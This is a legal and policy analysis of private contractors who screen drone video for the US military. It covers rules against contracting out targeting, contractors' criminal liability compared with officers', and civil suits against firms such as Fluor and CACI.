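Target nomination is the hardest case. Suppose contractors watch 40 men and nominate four. The officer can reject any of the four, but he may never see the evidence about the other 36. If he approves every nomination for months without looking at the video, the contractors are in effect selecting the targets, which Dickinson says the military does not allow drone contractors to do. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this, because careful analysts should produce nominations that officers accept. A record of how often officers examined the evidence and sent a nomination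 back would be more useful. Nominations generated by AI raise the same problem.

### Who can enforce the ban

Enforcement begins inside the agency that wants the service. One of its officials writes the determination for the contracting officer, and the agency resolves any disagreement before inviting bids. For military contracts, the determination must follow Instruction 1100.22, although officials seem to use the instruction infrequently. The White House budget office can review and change an agency's decision.

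An agency short of analysts is therefore the main judge of whether it may hire them from a firm. The Air Force was short of them in 2015, when an official told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was considering more contractors because it was struggling to process nearly half a million hours of video a year. Its lawyers may well have applied the rule honestly, but they worked for a service that badly needed the staff.

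The FAR's ban also has an exemption for personal services contracts that a statute permits. This is less alarming than it sounds, because officials supervise these contractors more closely than others, much as they would employees.

Even if a court ruled that a function was inherently governmental under the Constitution, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function”* (2014). There appears to be no public case of an agency cancelling a drone-analysis contract, or of the budget office overruling one, because the work was reserved for government staff. This is weak evidence that nobody enforces the ban, since a military lawyer can remove a task from a draft contract without leaving a public record. Dickinson acknowledges that such reviews may happen regularly, and she wants the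 Pentagon to publish the number of drone contractors in Central Command's quarterly reports.

### Ratio caps and a ban on nominations

A limit on the proportion of contractors would respond directly to Dickinson's concern. It would be easier to check than the quality of an officer's judgement, and it would help the military keep enough expertise. But officials would need to publish reliable headcounts and decide what to count. A cap across the whole Air Force would allow a single unit to be staffed almost entirely by contractors.

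A 20% cap on contractors would not have changed the screening team in Uruzgan either. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team of seven had one contractor (about 14%), who was the primary screener. That was the team's most influential post. Reserving it for the military would have been a more precise rule, though it might have clarified responsibility without preventing the strike.

An explicit ban on contractors nominating targets would turn the military's stated practice into a clearer rule. The procurement office could add it to the 2011 letter, or the Pentagon could add it to Instruction 1100.22. Nomination would be hard to define, however. AEVEX advertised for analysts who would write target descriptions, which an officer could simply sign. But a ban on every observation that might lead to a nomination would exclude contractors from screening altogether, much as the 30,000 letter-writers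 wanted.

A narrower rule would let contractors describe what they saw but require a government employee to examine the video and write the nomination. The employee could also record any disagreement with the contractor so that investigators could check it later. This review would take time from officers and government analysts, who are already in short supply. Commanders would be most tempted to skip the review during urgent missions, when an officer is also most likely to rely on a contractor's judgement.

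## Do contractors have weaker legal duties than officers?

An Air Force analyst who refuses an order or does her work carelessly can face a military trial, while a contractor who does the same usually risks only her job. The difference is much smaller for deliberate crimes. American prosecutors can charge either of them for knowingly helping to murder a civilian, though there appears to be no public case of anyone being charged over what they reported from a drone video.

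The table compares officers, civilians who work directly for the government, and contractors under American law and the law of war.

| | Officer | Government civilian | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to obey | Must obey lawful orders | Must follow lawful instructions to keep the job | Must do the work in the contract, mostly as the firm directs |
| Duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order | Yes | Yes, if obeying would be a crime | Yes, if obeying would be a crime |
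| Offence for wrongly refusing | Yes, under military law | Normally none | Normally none |
| Exposure to court-martial | Anywhere in the world | Only with forces "in the field", unless retired from the regular forces with pay | Only with forces "in the field", unless retired from the regular forces with pay |
| Exposure to civilian prosecution | Yes, but courts-martial usually handle crimes abroad | Yes, with gaps abroad | Yes, with gaps abroad |
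| War-crimes liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combatant's privilege | Yes, in a war between states | Usually not | Usually not |
| Command responsibility | Yes, for a commander | Possible for a superior with real control | Possible for a manager with real control |

### Refusing an order and doing the job badly

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the armed forces, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or to fail in one's duty, whether deliberately or through neglect. If the primary screener over Uruzgan had been an airman who saw a child on the video and neglected to report it, a court-martial could have convicted her of dereliction of duty even without intent to harm. The military could not ordinarily have brought that charge against the SAIC employee who held the post.

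The military can punish an officer for obeying a clearly unlawful order, as well as for refusing a lawful one. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, an officer accused of a crime can plead that he was following orders, but the defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

Most orders that trouble an analyst are less clear-cut. Under the Manual, an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. An airman who fears that a convoy is full of families generally has no right to stop tracking it, since tracking is lawful even if the commander later makes a terrible decision. A contractor with the same fear can stop working and leave. She may break the terms of her employment but commits no military offence.

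On this point, the contractor's weaker duty makes refusal easier, contrary to the worry that contractors will be too compliant. Whether contractors use that freedom depends on the practical consequences of refusing.

A civilian analyst employed by the government has legal duties closer to a contractor's than to an officer's. Her supervisor can discipline her directly for insubordination or neglect, but normally neither is a crime. Ordinary criminal law has no general defence of following orders, so she and the contractor, like anyone else, must refuse to commit crimes. A civilian who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that an operation was lawful may still have a defence.

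The military doesn't always use its greater powers over officers. After Uruzgan, General McChrystal imposed only reprimands and admonishments, which can damage a career but are not criminal convictions.

### When a court-martial can try a contractor

American courts-martial used to try civilians who accompanied the armed forces abroad. According to *United States v. Slatten* (2017), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court ended this practice in two rulings, in 1957 and 1960, because the trials denied civilians their constitutional rights.

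A narrower rule of military law still applied in wartime to people "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field". In 1970 the highest military court decided that the rule applied only in wars formally declared by Congress. Congress had declared none since the Second World War, so the rule had little use until 2006, when Congress extended it to "contingency operations". These include operations that the Secretary of Defense designates as likely to involve hostilities. The amended rule is Article 2(a)(10) of the military code.

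The first contractor to face trial under it was Alaa Mohammad Ali, a dual Iraqi-Canadian citizen who interpreted for an Army squad in Hit, Iraq. JURIST's *Civilian appeals conviction by US military court* (2011) describes him as the first civilian convicted under military law since the Vietnam War. He worked for L3 Communications, one of the firms the Bureau of Investigative Journalism later named in connection with drone analysis.

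In February 2008, another interpreter hit Ali on the head. Ali took a knife from the squad leader's belt, and a later confrontation left the other man with four cuts to the chest. The Army restricted Ali to a base complex, then confined him when he left it. He pleaded guilty to wrongful appropriation, making a false official statement and trying to impede the investigation. In return, prosecutors dropped the assault charge, according to Lawfare's *Military Jurisdiction Over Civilians*. After an appeal, his sentence was 115 days, which he had already served.

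The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces rejected Ali's argument that the military had no power to try him in *U.S. v. Ali* (2012). L3 had dismissed him before his trial, but the judges decided that he was still accompanying the force while it held him in custody. They took "in the field" to mean an area of actual fighting, and Ali easily qualified. He went on every mission with a squad that insurgents routinely attacked, took operational orders from its leader and wore a "U.S. Army" tape on his uniform.

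The judges upheld the trial because Ali was a foreigner, tried abroad, who had no substantial connection with the United States. An American contractor would have a much stronger claim to a grand jury and a trial by jury, and the decision doesn't settle whether a court-martial could try an American contractor. All the judges agreed on the result, but Lawfare criticised their conflicting reasons. In *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan*, the Congressional Research Service expected a constitutional challenge to any such trial.

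Commanders have hardly used their power to court-martial civilians. UCMJ Defense's *Overview of the court-martial jurisdiction under amended article 2(a)(10), UCMJ*, a guide on a defence lawyers' website, lists Ali as the only civilian tried under the amended rule. It also describes a March 2008 Pentagon memo requiring commanders to send each case to the Secretary of Defense and the Justice Department first, in case civilian prosecutors want to take it.

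The rule might still apply to some analysts. AEVEX employees writing target descriptions at an African base under attack could be "in the field" if the forces there were conducting a contingency operation. An analyst at Hurlburt Field, in Florida, is less likely to qualify because the base is far from the fighting.

Some contractors in Florida are subject to military law for a different reason. The code applies everywhere to retired members of the regular forces who are entitled to retirement pay, whoever employs them now. A firm may well hire a retired Air Force analyst. For her, the provision mainly means that a court-martial could try her for a serious crime. Her employer's instructions don't become military orders, so leaving the job still wouldn't be disobedience. The provision doesn't cover analysts who left the service after a few years without a pension.

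### Civilian courts and crimes abroad

Once courts-martial could no longer try civilians, many crimes at American bases abroad went unpunished. Most federal criminal laws apply only at home, and host countries often declined to prosecute when the victim was also American. Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) in 2000 to close this gap. The act allows prosecutors to charge a person who, while working for or accompanying the forces abroad, does something that would be punishable by more than a year in prison if done on federal territory.

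The Act originally covered the Defense Department's own civilians and contractors. Congress extended it in 2004, after contractors hired through the Interior Department committed offences at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. It now covers other agencies' contractors "to the extent" that their employment relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission overseas, so it may not cover a contractor on a purely diplomatic or intelligence programme. The Act also excludes nationals of the host country, which is why Ali went before a court-martial.

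Prosecutors normally cannot use the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) against officers who are still subject to military law. They can use it against an officer who has left the service or who is charged alongside a civilian.

The proposed Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act would have filled some of the gaps. The Senate version reached the floor in June 2011, but that Congress adjourned without further action on it or the House version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act*.

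### The Nisour Square prosecutions

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a security firm working for the State Department, drove four armoured vehicles into Nisour Square, a roundabout in Baghdad, and stopped the traffic. Their shift leader had ignored orders to meet another team at a checkpoint, which for a soldier could have been an offence in itself. A few minutes later the guards fired on a white Kia and then on people trying to hide or escape. They killed 14 unarmed civilians and wounded at least 17, according to UN Geneva (2020).

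A Blackwater intelligence analyst had flagged the Kia days earlier as a type of car that might carry a bomb. The warning may have made the guards more willing to shoot, but prosecutors charged guards who were in the square. An analyst who gives such a warning in good faith commits no crime.

The State Department had required the guards to give statements soon after the shooting. In 2009 a judge dismissed the case because some of the grand jury evidence relied on those statements, which the government could not use against the men who made them. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and the government began again with new prosecutors and a new grand jury. By then it was too late to charge one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder instead.

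In October 2014, seven years after the shooting, a jury convicted four guards. Slatten received a life sentence, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard each received 30 years and a day, according to the Justice Department. The appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction in 2017. It ruled that he should have had a separate trial, at which his lawyers could have used a co-defendant's statement that the co-defendant, not Slatten, had fired first. It also found the 30-year minimum sentence unconstitutionally harsh for the other three.

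Slatten's next jury could not agree on a verdict. After a retrial that began in November 2018, another jury convicted him and he received a second life sentence, the Justice Department reported. In September 2019 a judge resentenced the others to 180, 168 and 151 months, or about 12½ to 15 years (Justice Department, 2019).

The appeal also depended on whether MEJA covered the guards. Because Blackwater worked for the State Department, prosecutors had to prove that the guards' jobs supported the Defense Department's mission. They presented evidence that the mission included rebuilding Iraq, and that Blackwater had freed Army platoons from escorting diplomats. The judges found this sufficient. Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that link for a contractor working directly for the Defense Department, as most known drone contractors do.

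On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four men. The Justice Department's *Presidential Pardons* notes that nobody can appeal against a pardon. Jelena Aparac, who chaired a UN working group on mercenaries, called the pardons "an affront to justice". CBS News reported that a defence lawyer said Slough and his colleagues should never have spent a minute in prison.

Presidents can pardon officers too. In 2019 Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant convicted by court-martial of murdering two Afghan men. Lorance's trial ended about 13 months after the killings, while the first verdict in the Nisour Square case took seven years. Two cases are too few to show that courts-martial are generally faster, but the Army didn't have to argue about whose mission Lorance was supporting, as prosecutors did in the Nisour Square case.

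### A screener in Florida

Suppose a contractor at Hurlburt Field, Florida, types that a man in Afghanistan is carrying a rifle when she knows it is a spade, and a crew kills him. MEJA doesn't apply, because she acted inside the United States. A court-martial can't try her either unless she is a retired member of the regular forces, because Florida is not an area of fighting. She may still be easier to prosecute than a contractor abroad, because ordinary federal law applies to what she does in the United States.

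Prosecutors could start with the false statements law, which makes it a crime to lie deliberately to the government about something material. If she had agreed with someone else to have the man killed, they could also charge her under a federal law against conspiring in the United States to commit murder abroad.

Prosecutors could also use the War Crimes Act. Its text in the U.S. Code covers war crimes committed inside or outside the country. In a conflict with an armed group such as the Taliban, these include intentionally killing people taking no active part in the fighting, or conspiring to do so. The sentence can be life imprisonment, or death if a victim dies.

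A 2023 amendment extended the Act to offences committed partly in the United States and to foreign suspects present there. It made little difference to American screeners, because the Act already covered American offenders. Before any prosecution, a senior Justice Department official must certify in writing that the prosecution is in the public interest, and no court can review the certificate.

The Act's murder offence excludes collateral damage and deaths incident to a lawful attack. An analyst who correctly identifies a fighter does not commit this offence just because the missile also kills his neighbour. The offence also requires intent, which she lacks if she honestly believes that a farmer's spade is a rifle.

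Contractors clearly have a weaker legal duty than officers when it comes to honest mistakes. Federal law makes some grossly negligent killings involuntary manslaughter, but the offence mainly applies on federal territory, and it is doubtful whether typing a message in Florida would bring a death in Afghanistan under that law. An airman who made the same mistake through neglect could be charged with dereliction. The errors in the Uruzgan screeners' reports, such as the count of "no females", look like honest mistakes, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that anyone lied.

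A contractor's firm might face a civil suit, since the Supreme Court has refused to impose a blanket bar on state-law injury claims arising from war zones (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules entitle the contractor to training in the law of war. *225.371 Contractor personnel supporting U.S. Armed Forces deployed outside the United States* includes such training. *225.371-1 Scope* could cover her because the troops she supports are abroad, or it could cover only contractors who deploy with them. Her firm can train her anyway, and should if her reports may lead to a strike.

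### Taking part in hostilities without a uniform

Whether an enemy may lawfully attack a contractor depends on whether she is taking a direct part in hostilities at the time. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed a test with three requirements:

- The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack.
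- It must cause the harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the other.

The committee gave analyzing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces as an example of direct participation. A screener who tells a crew preparing to fire that a man is armed probably meets the test, but one who spends a month recording a village's daily routine may not. The guidance isn't binding, and Kels cites the controversy over it as evidence that direct participation is hard to define.

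The Taliban had little chance of attacking an analyst in Florida, so who could prosecute her matters more. Without the combatant's privilege, a killing that the law of war permits may still be murder under the law of the country where the victim died. Kels suggests that support work is less likely to break a country's ordinary laws, so an analyst would need the privilege less than someone who fires the missile.

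A government can sometimes obtain the privilege for people outside its regular forces by incorporating their unit into its armed forces. The established rule covers paramilitary and armed police units and requires the government to notify the other side. Kels reports that Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, thinks contractors are generally poor candidates for this.

Contractors who fly military drones are also entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured, because the Third Geneva Convention grants it to civilian members of military aircraft crews. Ian Henderson, an Australian air force officer, argues that they should keep that status even when they take part in hostilities, because crewing a military aircraft almost always involves taking part. But it wouldn't give them a soldier's immunity from prosecution for killing.

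The legal difference between officers and contractors is narrower in wars against armed groups, such as the one in Afghanistan at the time of the Uruzgan strike. The treaties provide for combatant status only in wars between states. Henderson argues that government forces should have an equivalent privilege in other wars, and that a government may decide who fights for it. On his view, contractors could have the privilege too. If he is wrong, officers may also lack it and may have to rely on agreements with the country where they are fighting.

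### Commanders, managers and voluntary codes

A military commander can be criminally responsible for war crimes that his subordinates commit, even if he didn't order them. He is generally responsible only if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The War Crimes Act has no separate offence for this failure, so American prosecutors would need another basis for a charge, such as dereliction of duty in a court-martial.

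The contractor who oversaw six enlisted analysts during the Uruzgan mission was probably not a superior in this sense. She could correct their work, but only the military could punish them. If one of them had deliberately sent false reports, the analysts' commander at Hurlburt Field would have been responsible for any failure to act. It is less clear who would be responsible for failing to act on a contractor's crimes, because the contractor's managers and the military may each control part of the work.

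The Montreux Document, which the United States and 16 other states endorsed in 2008, came from an initiative by the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It restates the existing law that superiors, including officials and company managers, may be liable for international crimes by contractors under their effective control, though a contract alone doesn't make them liable. The document also recommends good practices, such as considering, before hiring a firm, whether the work might draw its staff into direct participation in hostilities. It would be sensible to consider this for a screening contract, but the document is not a treaty, so a government could ignore the recommendation without breaking the law.

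Security firms have had an International Code of Conduct since 2010. Firms that sign it promise to respect human rights and the law of war, and to stop their staff from using superior orders as an excuse for crimes such as torture. An association in Geneva certifies and monitors its member firms, and can suspend or expel them, but it cannot prosecute anyone. A government can give the code more force by writing it into a contract, as the US State Department has done for firms that guard its diplomats.

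The code suits Blackwater's kind of work better than a screener's. Its definition of security services centres on guarding people and property and jobs that require staff to carry or operate a weapon. A firm that supplies only video analysts could reasonably argue that the code doesn't cover it.

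## Can victims sue the firm?

Victims of a military mistake can seldom win damages from the US government or the officers involved, so suing a private firm may be their best chance of compensation. In April 2026 the Supreme Court made such suits easier for people who can sue under a US state's ordinary injury law. Two months later it removed the main legal basis for foreigners to sue a firm for violating international law.

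### Suing the government or an officer

Nobody can sue the US government for damages unless Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits over injuries that federal employees wrongfully cause, but it excludes claims based on officials' policy choices, claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country. Either of the last two exceptions would probably defeat a suit by the families of the people killed in Uruzgan.

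Officers used to be easier to sue. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed orders, because the orders exceeded the president's legal authority. Congress appears to have covered the cost. Today, when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, a statute generally makes the government the defendant instead, and the government can claim its own immunity.

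Victims can sometimes sue an official for violating their constitutional rights under the 1971 decision *Bivens*. The Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of *Bivens* claim, and a foreigner injured abroad would find it very hard to bring one. According to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Being a Cry Baby'* (2026), lawyers for a prison nurse asked the justices in November 2026 to overturn *Bivens*.

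The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover contractors, so firms have had to look elsewhere for protection.

### Protection for following instructions

The oldest defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction*, a 1940 case about a firm that built dikes in the Missouri River for the government. The work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court ruled that the firm owed them nothing, because it had only done what the government lawfully authorised. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no legal power to grant it.

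Firms have argued that *Yearsley* gives them a share of the government's immunity. GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, made this argument after a former detainee, Alejandro Menocal, sued over its work rules. Detainees had to clean common areas without pay, and those who refused risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. A trial judge found that GEO's contract had not instructed it to adopt these rules, and GEO appealed before trial.

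In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that GEO could not appeal yet, with all nine justices agreeing on the result. *Yearsley* lets a contractor argue that it acted lawfully, but it doesn't excuse the contractor from trial. The ruling makes it harder for a firm to delay a case by appealing early. Menocal, who was detained in 2014, had been waiting for more than a decade.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gave manufacturers a different defence. After a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter crash, his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward, so the manufacturer could not obey both the contract and the duty that the father said state law imposed. The Supreme Court held that federal law could displace state law in such a conflict, which lawyers call preemption. It protected a supplier if:

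- the government had approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them; and
- the supplier had warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

The Court gave an air conditioner as a contrasting example. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also add any safety feature state law requires. The contract and state law don't conflict, so an injured person can still sue.

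Lower courts later used *Boyle* to create a much wider defence called battlefield preemption. It began with *Saleh v. Titan*, a suit by Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to dismiss all claims against the contractors Titan and CACI. The dissenting judge, Merrick Garland, criticised the "breadth of the protective cloak" that his colleagues had given contractors (Common Dreams, 2010).

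Under the *Saleh* rule, a wartime claim failed if the firm's staff were integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command, whether or not anyone in the military had ordered the harmful conduct. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, South Carolina and nearby states, adopted the rule in 2014. The rule could have given SAIC a strong defense after Uruzgan, since its screener was supporting a combat mission from inside an Air Force unit.

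### The bombing at Bagram

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected battlefield preemption in a case brought by Winston Hencely, an American soldier. On Veterans Day in 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked towards a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, wearing a suicide vest. Hencely, then a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him. The vest exploded, killing five people and wounding 17, including Hencely, who was left permanently disabled.

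Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a large military contractor. The military knew he had once been involved with the Taliban but approved him under "Afghan First", a policy of hiring local people to support the economy. Base rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except his work site and keep him in constant view.

Army investigators concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible. It had let Nayeb borrow tools he didn't need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. At the end of his shift, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him off the base. Nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

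Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit applied its battlefield rule and dismissed the case, even though it assumed that Fluor had broken the military's instructions. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it hadn't told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas wrote that even if federal law protects battlefield decisions from state-law suits, it protects only conduct that a court can reasonably treat as the military's own.

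Thomas added that Fluor should have expected this. In 2008 the Defense Department had warned contractors not to count on the government's immunity to avoid accountability for their own actions.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the federal government sole power over war, leaving no room for state injury law. He also expected the trial to become an inquiry into military policy. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so its lawyers might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. Alito warned that a contractor who fears a lawsuit might weigh a commander's needs against what a jury could decide years later.

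Alito is probably right that the military's choices will be hard to avoid at trial, because Fluor's defence will raise them even though Hencely's claim is about Fluor's failure to follow the rules. That is a reason for judges to limit the evidence or for Congress to step in, but a weaker reason to protect a firm that, according to the Army, ignored the Army's precautions. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor must pay.

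The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the Fluor ruling also overrides the Washington appeals court's version of the battlefield rule. The Iraqis in *Saleh* therefore lost under a rule the Supreme Court has since rejected, although this is very unlikely to help them now.

### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

CACI supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib in 2003. Between October and December of that year, they and American soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* that soldiers who had worked under CACI employees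 faced courts-martial. CACI has always denied wrongdoing.

The suit began in 2008. The three men whose claims reached a verdict were Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal; Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit vendor; and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. They started with 20 claims, some under state law and others under international law. After years of appeals, only two were left: conspiracy to commit torture, and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

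The first jury failed to agree on a verdict in spring 2024. That November, a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total. It was the only suit by victims of post-September 11 torture to reach trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

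The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026 by two votes to one. Its reasons for rejecting CACI's defences are worth knowing, even though the judgment didn't last:

- CACI claimed a share of the government's immunity, but it had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts of abuse.
- It said judges shouldn't review military decisions. The majority replied that courts may not be able to judge whether military conduct was reasonable, but they can judge whether it was lawful.
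- It relied on *Saleh*, which concerned state law, whereas the remaining claims were federal.
- It complained that state secrets had hampered its defence, but it had still been able to contest the abuse and its own involvement at trial.

The two surviving claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court suggested in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* that judges might allow a few modern human rights claims under the statute. The Court reconsidered that suggestion in a case against Cisco Systems. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that the company had designed a surveillance system that helped the authorities find and torture them.

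On 23 June 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this power belongs to Congress and that such cases nearly always interfere with foreign policy. The majority left in place claims for three offences that lawyers recognised in 1789: violating safe conducts, infringing ambassadors' rights, and piracy. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) without admitting it.

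CACI (2026) told the Fourth Circuit in July that *Cisco* ended the case. The Iraqis answered that their treatment was analogous to piracy because CACI, like pirates, had sought profit and acted cruelly, without any government's permission and in a place no foreign government controlled. The comparison had some basis, since the court itself had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March.

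The argument didn't persuade the judges a second time. On 28 August 2026, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, the Fourth Circuit panel threw out the verdict and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, wrote separately that the men had never brought a piracy claim and that piracy means robbery at sea. If torture on land counted, he added, so would any modern human rights violation. He also thought the statute didn't apply to conduct in Iraq.

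In the August ruling, the judges decided that the men had no right to bring these claims. They did not change the jury's findings about the facts, so the ruling didn't clear CACI. The dismissal was "without prejudice", which means it doesn't by itself prevent a new suit, but a claim about events in 2003 would probably be too late. The ruling also ended CACI's attempt to make the United States reimburse it for any damages.

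On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, arguing that the Fourth Circuit had misapplied *Cisco*, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*. The justices take few such cases, and this one would require the *Cisco* majority to read its list of three offences broadly. If the Court declines to hear the case, CACI will owe the men nothing after 18 years of litigation.

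*Cisco* also makes settlements less likely, because a firm has much less reason to settle a claim that a judge must dismiss. Barrett noted that few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more had obtained large settlements.

### When obedience is the safer choice

These cases give a firm that supplies analysts a fairly clear idea of its legal risk. The table shows how they apply to claims under state law.

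| What the analyst does | The firm's likely position if someone is hurt |
|---|---|
| Carries out a lawful instruction | Protected, because the decision was the government's |
| Ignores an instruction | Exposed, as Fluor was |
| Makes a careless choice that the instructions left open | Probably exposed, like the maker of the air conditioner |
| Refuses a lawful instruction | Exposed if the refusal causes the harm |
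| Carries out an unlawful instruction | Unclear |

A firm that wants to avoid damages should therefore tell its staff to follow the military's instructions closely. This is often good for civilians too. If the rules require a screener to report every child she sees, the threat of a lawsuit gives her firm a reason to make sure she does. Fluor's case is about a failure to follow instructions, and the Bagram bombing might not have happened if the company had obeyed them.

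The law does little for an analyst who objects. If she refuses to help with a strike and the people on the ground survive, nobody has an injury to sue over, so her good judgement doesn't help her firm in court. The firm may still have to explain to the Air Force why she stopped work. If she refuses and an ambush kills American soldiers, their families might sue the firm, so a manager thinking only about liability would prefer that she comply.

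If an officer orders a screener to report every man near a compound as armed, whatever she sees, *Yearsley* shouldn't protect her firm. No officer can lawfully authorise false reports that get people killed. In the GEO case, the justices confirmed that the *Yearsley* defence doesn't apply when a contractor acts on an illegal authorisation.

*Hencely* is less helpful here. Its test is whether the conduct was really the military's own decision, and an unlawful order is still a military decision. The majority didn't say whether federal law would protect a firm that followed one. The 1804 case of the Danish ship and the GEO ruling suggest it would not, so a firm would be taking a serious risk by relying on the order. Its staff might also face criminal charges.

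Clearly unlawful orders are probably rare in video analysis. More often, an analyst will doubt the facts behind a lawful instruction. Obeying is then the safest course for the firm, even if the analyst turns out to be right.

### If a family from Uruzgan sued today

*Cisco* rules out a claim under international law, and a careless report would hardly have supported one anyway. A foreign family can still sue an American firm under state law. The *Cisco* plaintiffs are now trying to continue with state-law claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

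The family might start with the screeners' mistaken report of "no females". After *Hencely*, SAIC couldn't have the case dismissed just because the mistake happened during combat. But the family would have to show that the screener was careless, not just limited by poor video, and that her report contributed to the deaths. SAIC would point to the Air Force crew who altered her messages and the Army captain who ordered the attack. It could also cite General McHale's finding in the screeners' favour.

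By that stage the jury would be close to judging the captain's decision, which is the kind of question that *Hencely* may still keep out of court. The family would need the screeners' chat log, and the government could claim that parts of it are state secrets. The judge might have to apply Afghan law, because many states use the law of the place where the injury happened. Alito pointed out that Afghanistan's civil code devotes a single sentence to the basic duty to compensate for harm. Time limits would probably defeat a real suit over a 2010 strike before a court reached these issues.

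Such families may therefore be able to expect only the Army's payments of $5,000 for each death, while the jury awarded each of the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs $14 million. Some victims still sue the government itself. *Survivors Sue Trump Admin. Over 'Illegal' Boat Strikes* (Curley, 2026) reports that 16 fishermen who survived an American drone strike off Ecuador sued in November. They may be able to argue that the exception for wartime combat doesn't apply because there was no war, though other exceptions could still block them.

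American soldiers face fewer of these obstacles, as Hencely's case shows. If a screener carelessly misses an ambush, the dead soldiers' families can sue her firm in their own country and language, perhaps under familiar law. The victims when she carelessly mistakes a spade for a rifle are likely to be foreigners with little chance of compensation. A firm concerned only with damages would therefore prefer its analysts to report too many threats rather than too few.

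There is no evidence that any firm has trained its analysts this way, and the Uruzgan screeners were hesitant about weapons. The effect may be small compared with that of an analyst's own conscience or her firm's wish to keep the contract.

Congress could change these incentives. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could leave the matter to the courts, bar suits against combat contractors as it has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, or protect only firms that follow specific government commands. A complete bar would remove the risk Fluor now faces for ignoring safety rules. Protecting only specific commands would give firms a reason to ask for detailed written instructions but would still reward obedience. A more direct remedy would be to protect a firm from contract penalties when its staff refuse an instruction they reasonably believe is unlawful.

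## Who supervises contractor analysts?

During a mission, an Air Force commander can supervise a contractor almost as closely as an airman. After a mistake, the commander can discipline an airman directly but has to go through a contracting officer and the contractor's firm to deal with a contractor.

### Two lines of control

A contractor on a watch floor, the room where analysts follow live video, takes daily direction from the military unit she works with. The shift leader decides what she watches, can challenge what she types and can give her seat to someone else. The Air Force was referring to this supervision in 2015 when it said that its own staff oversaw contractors in real time.

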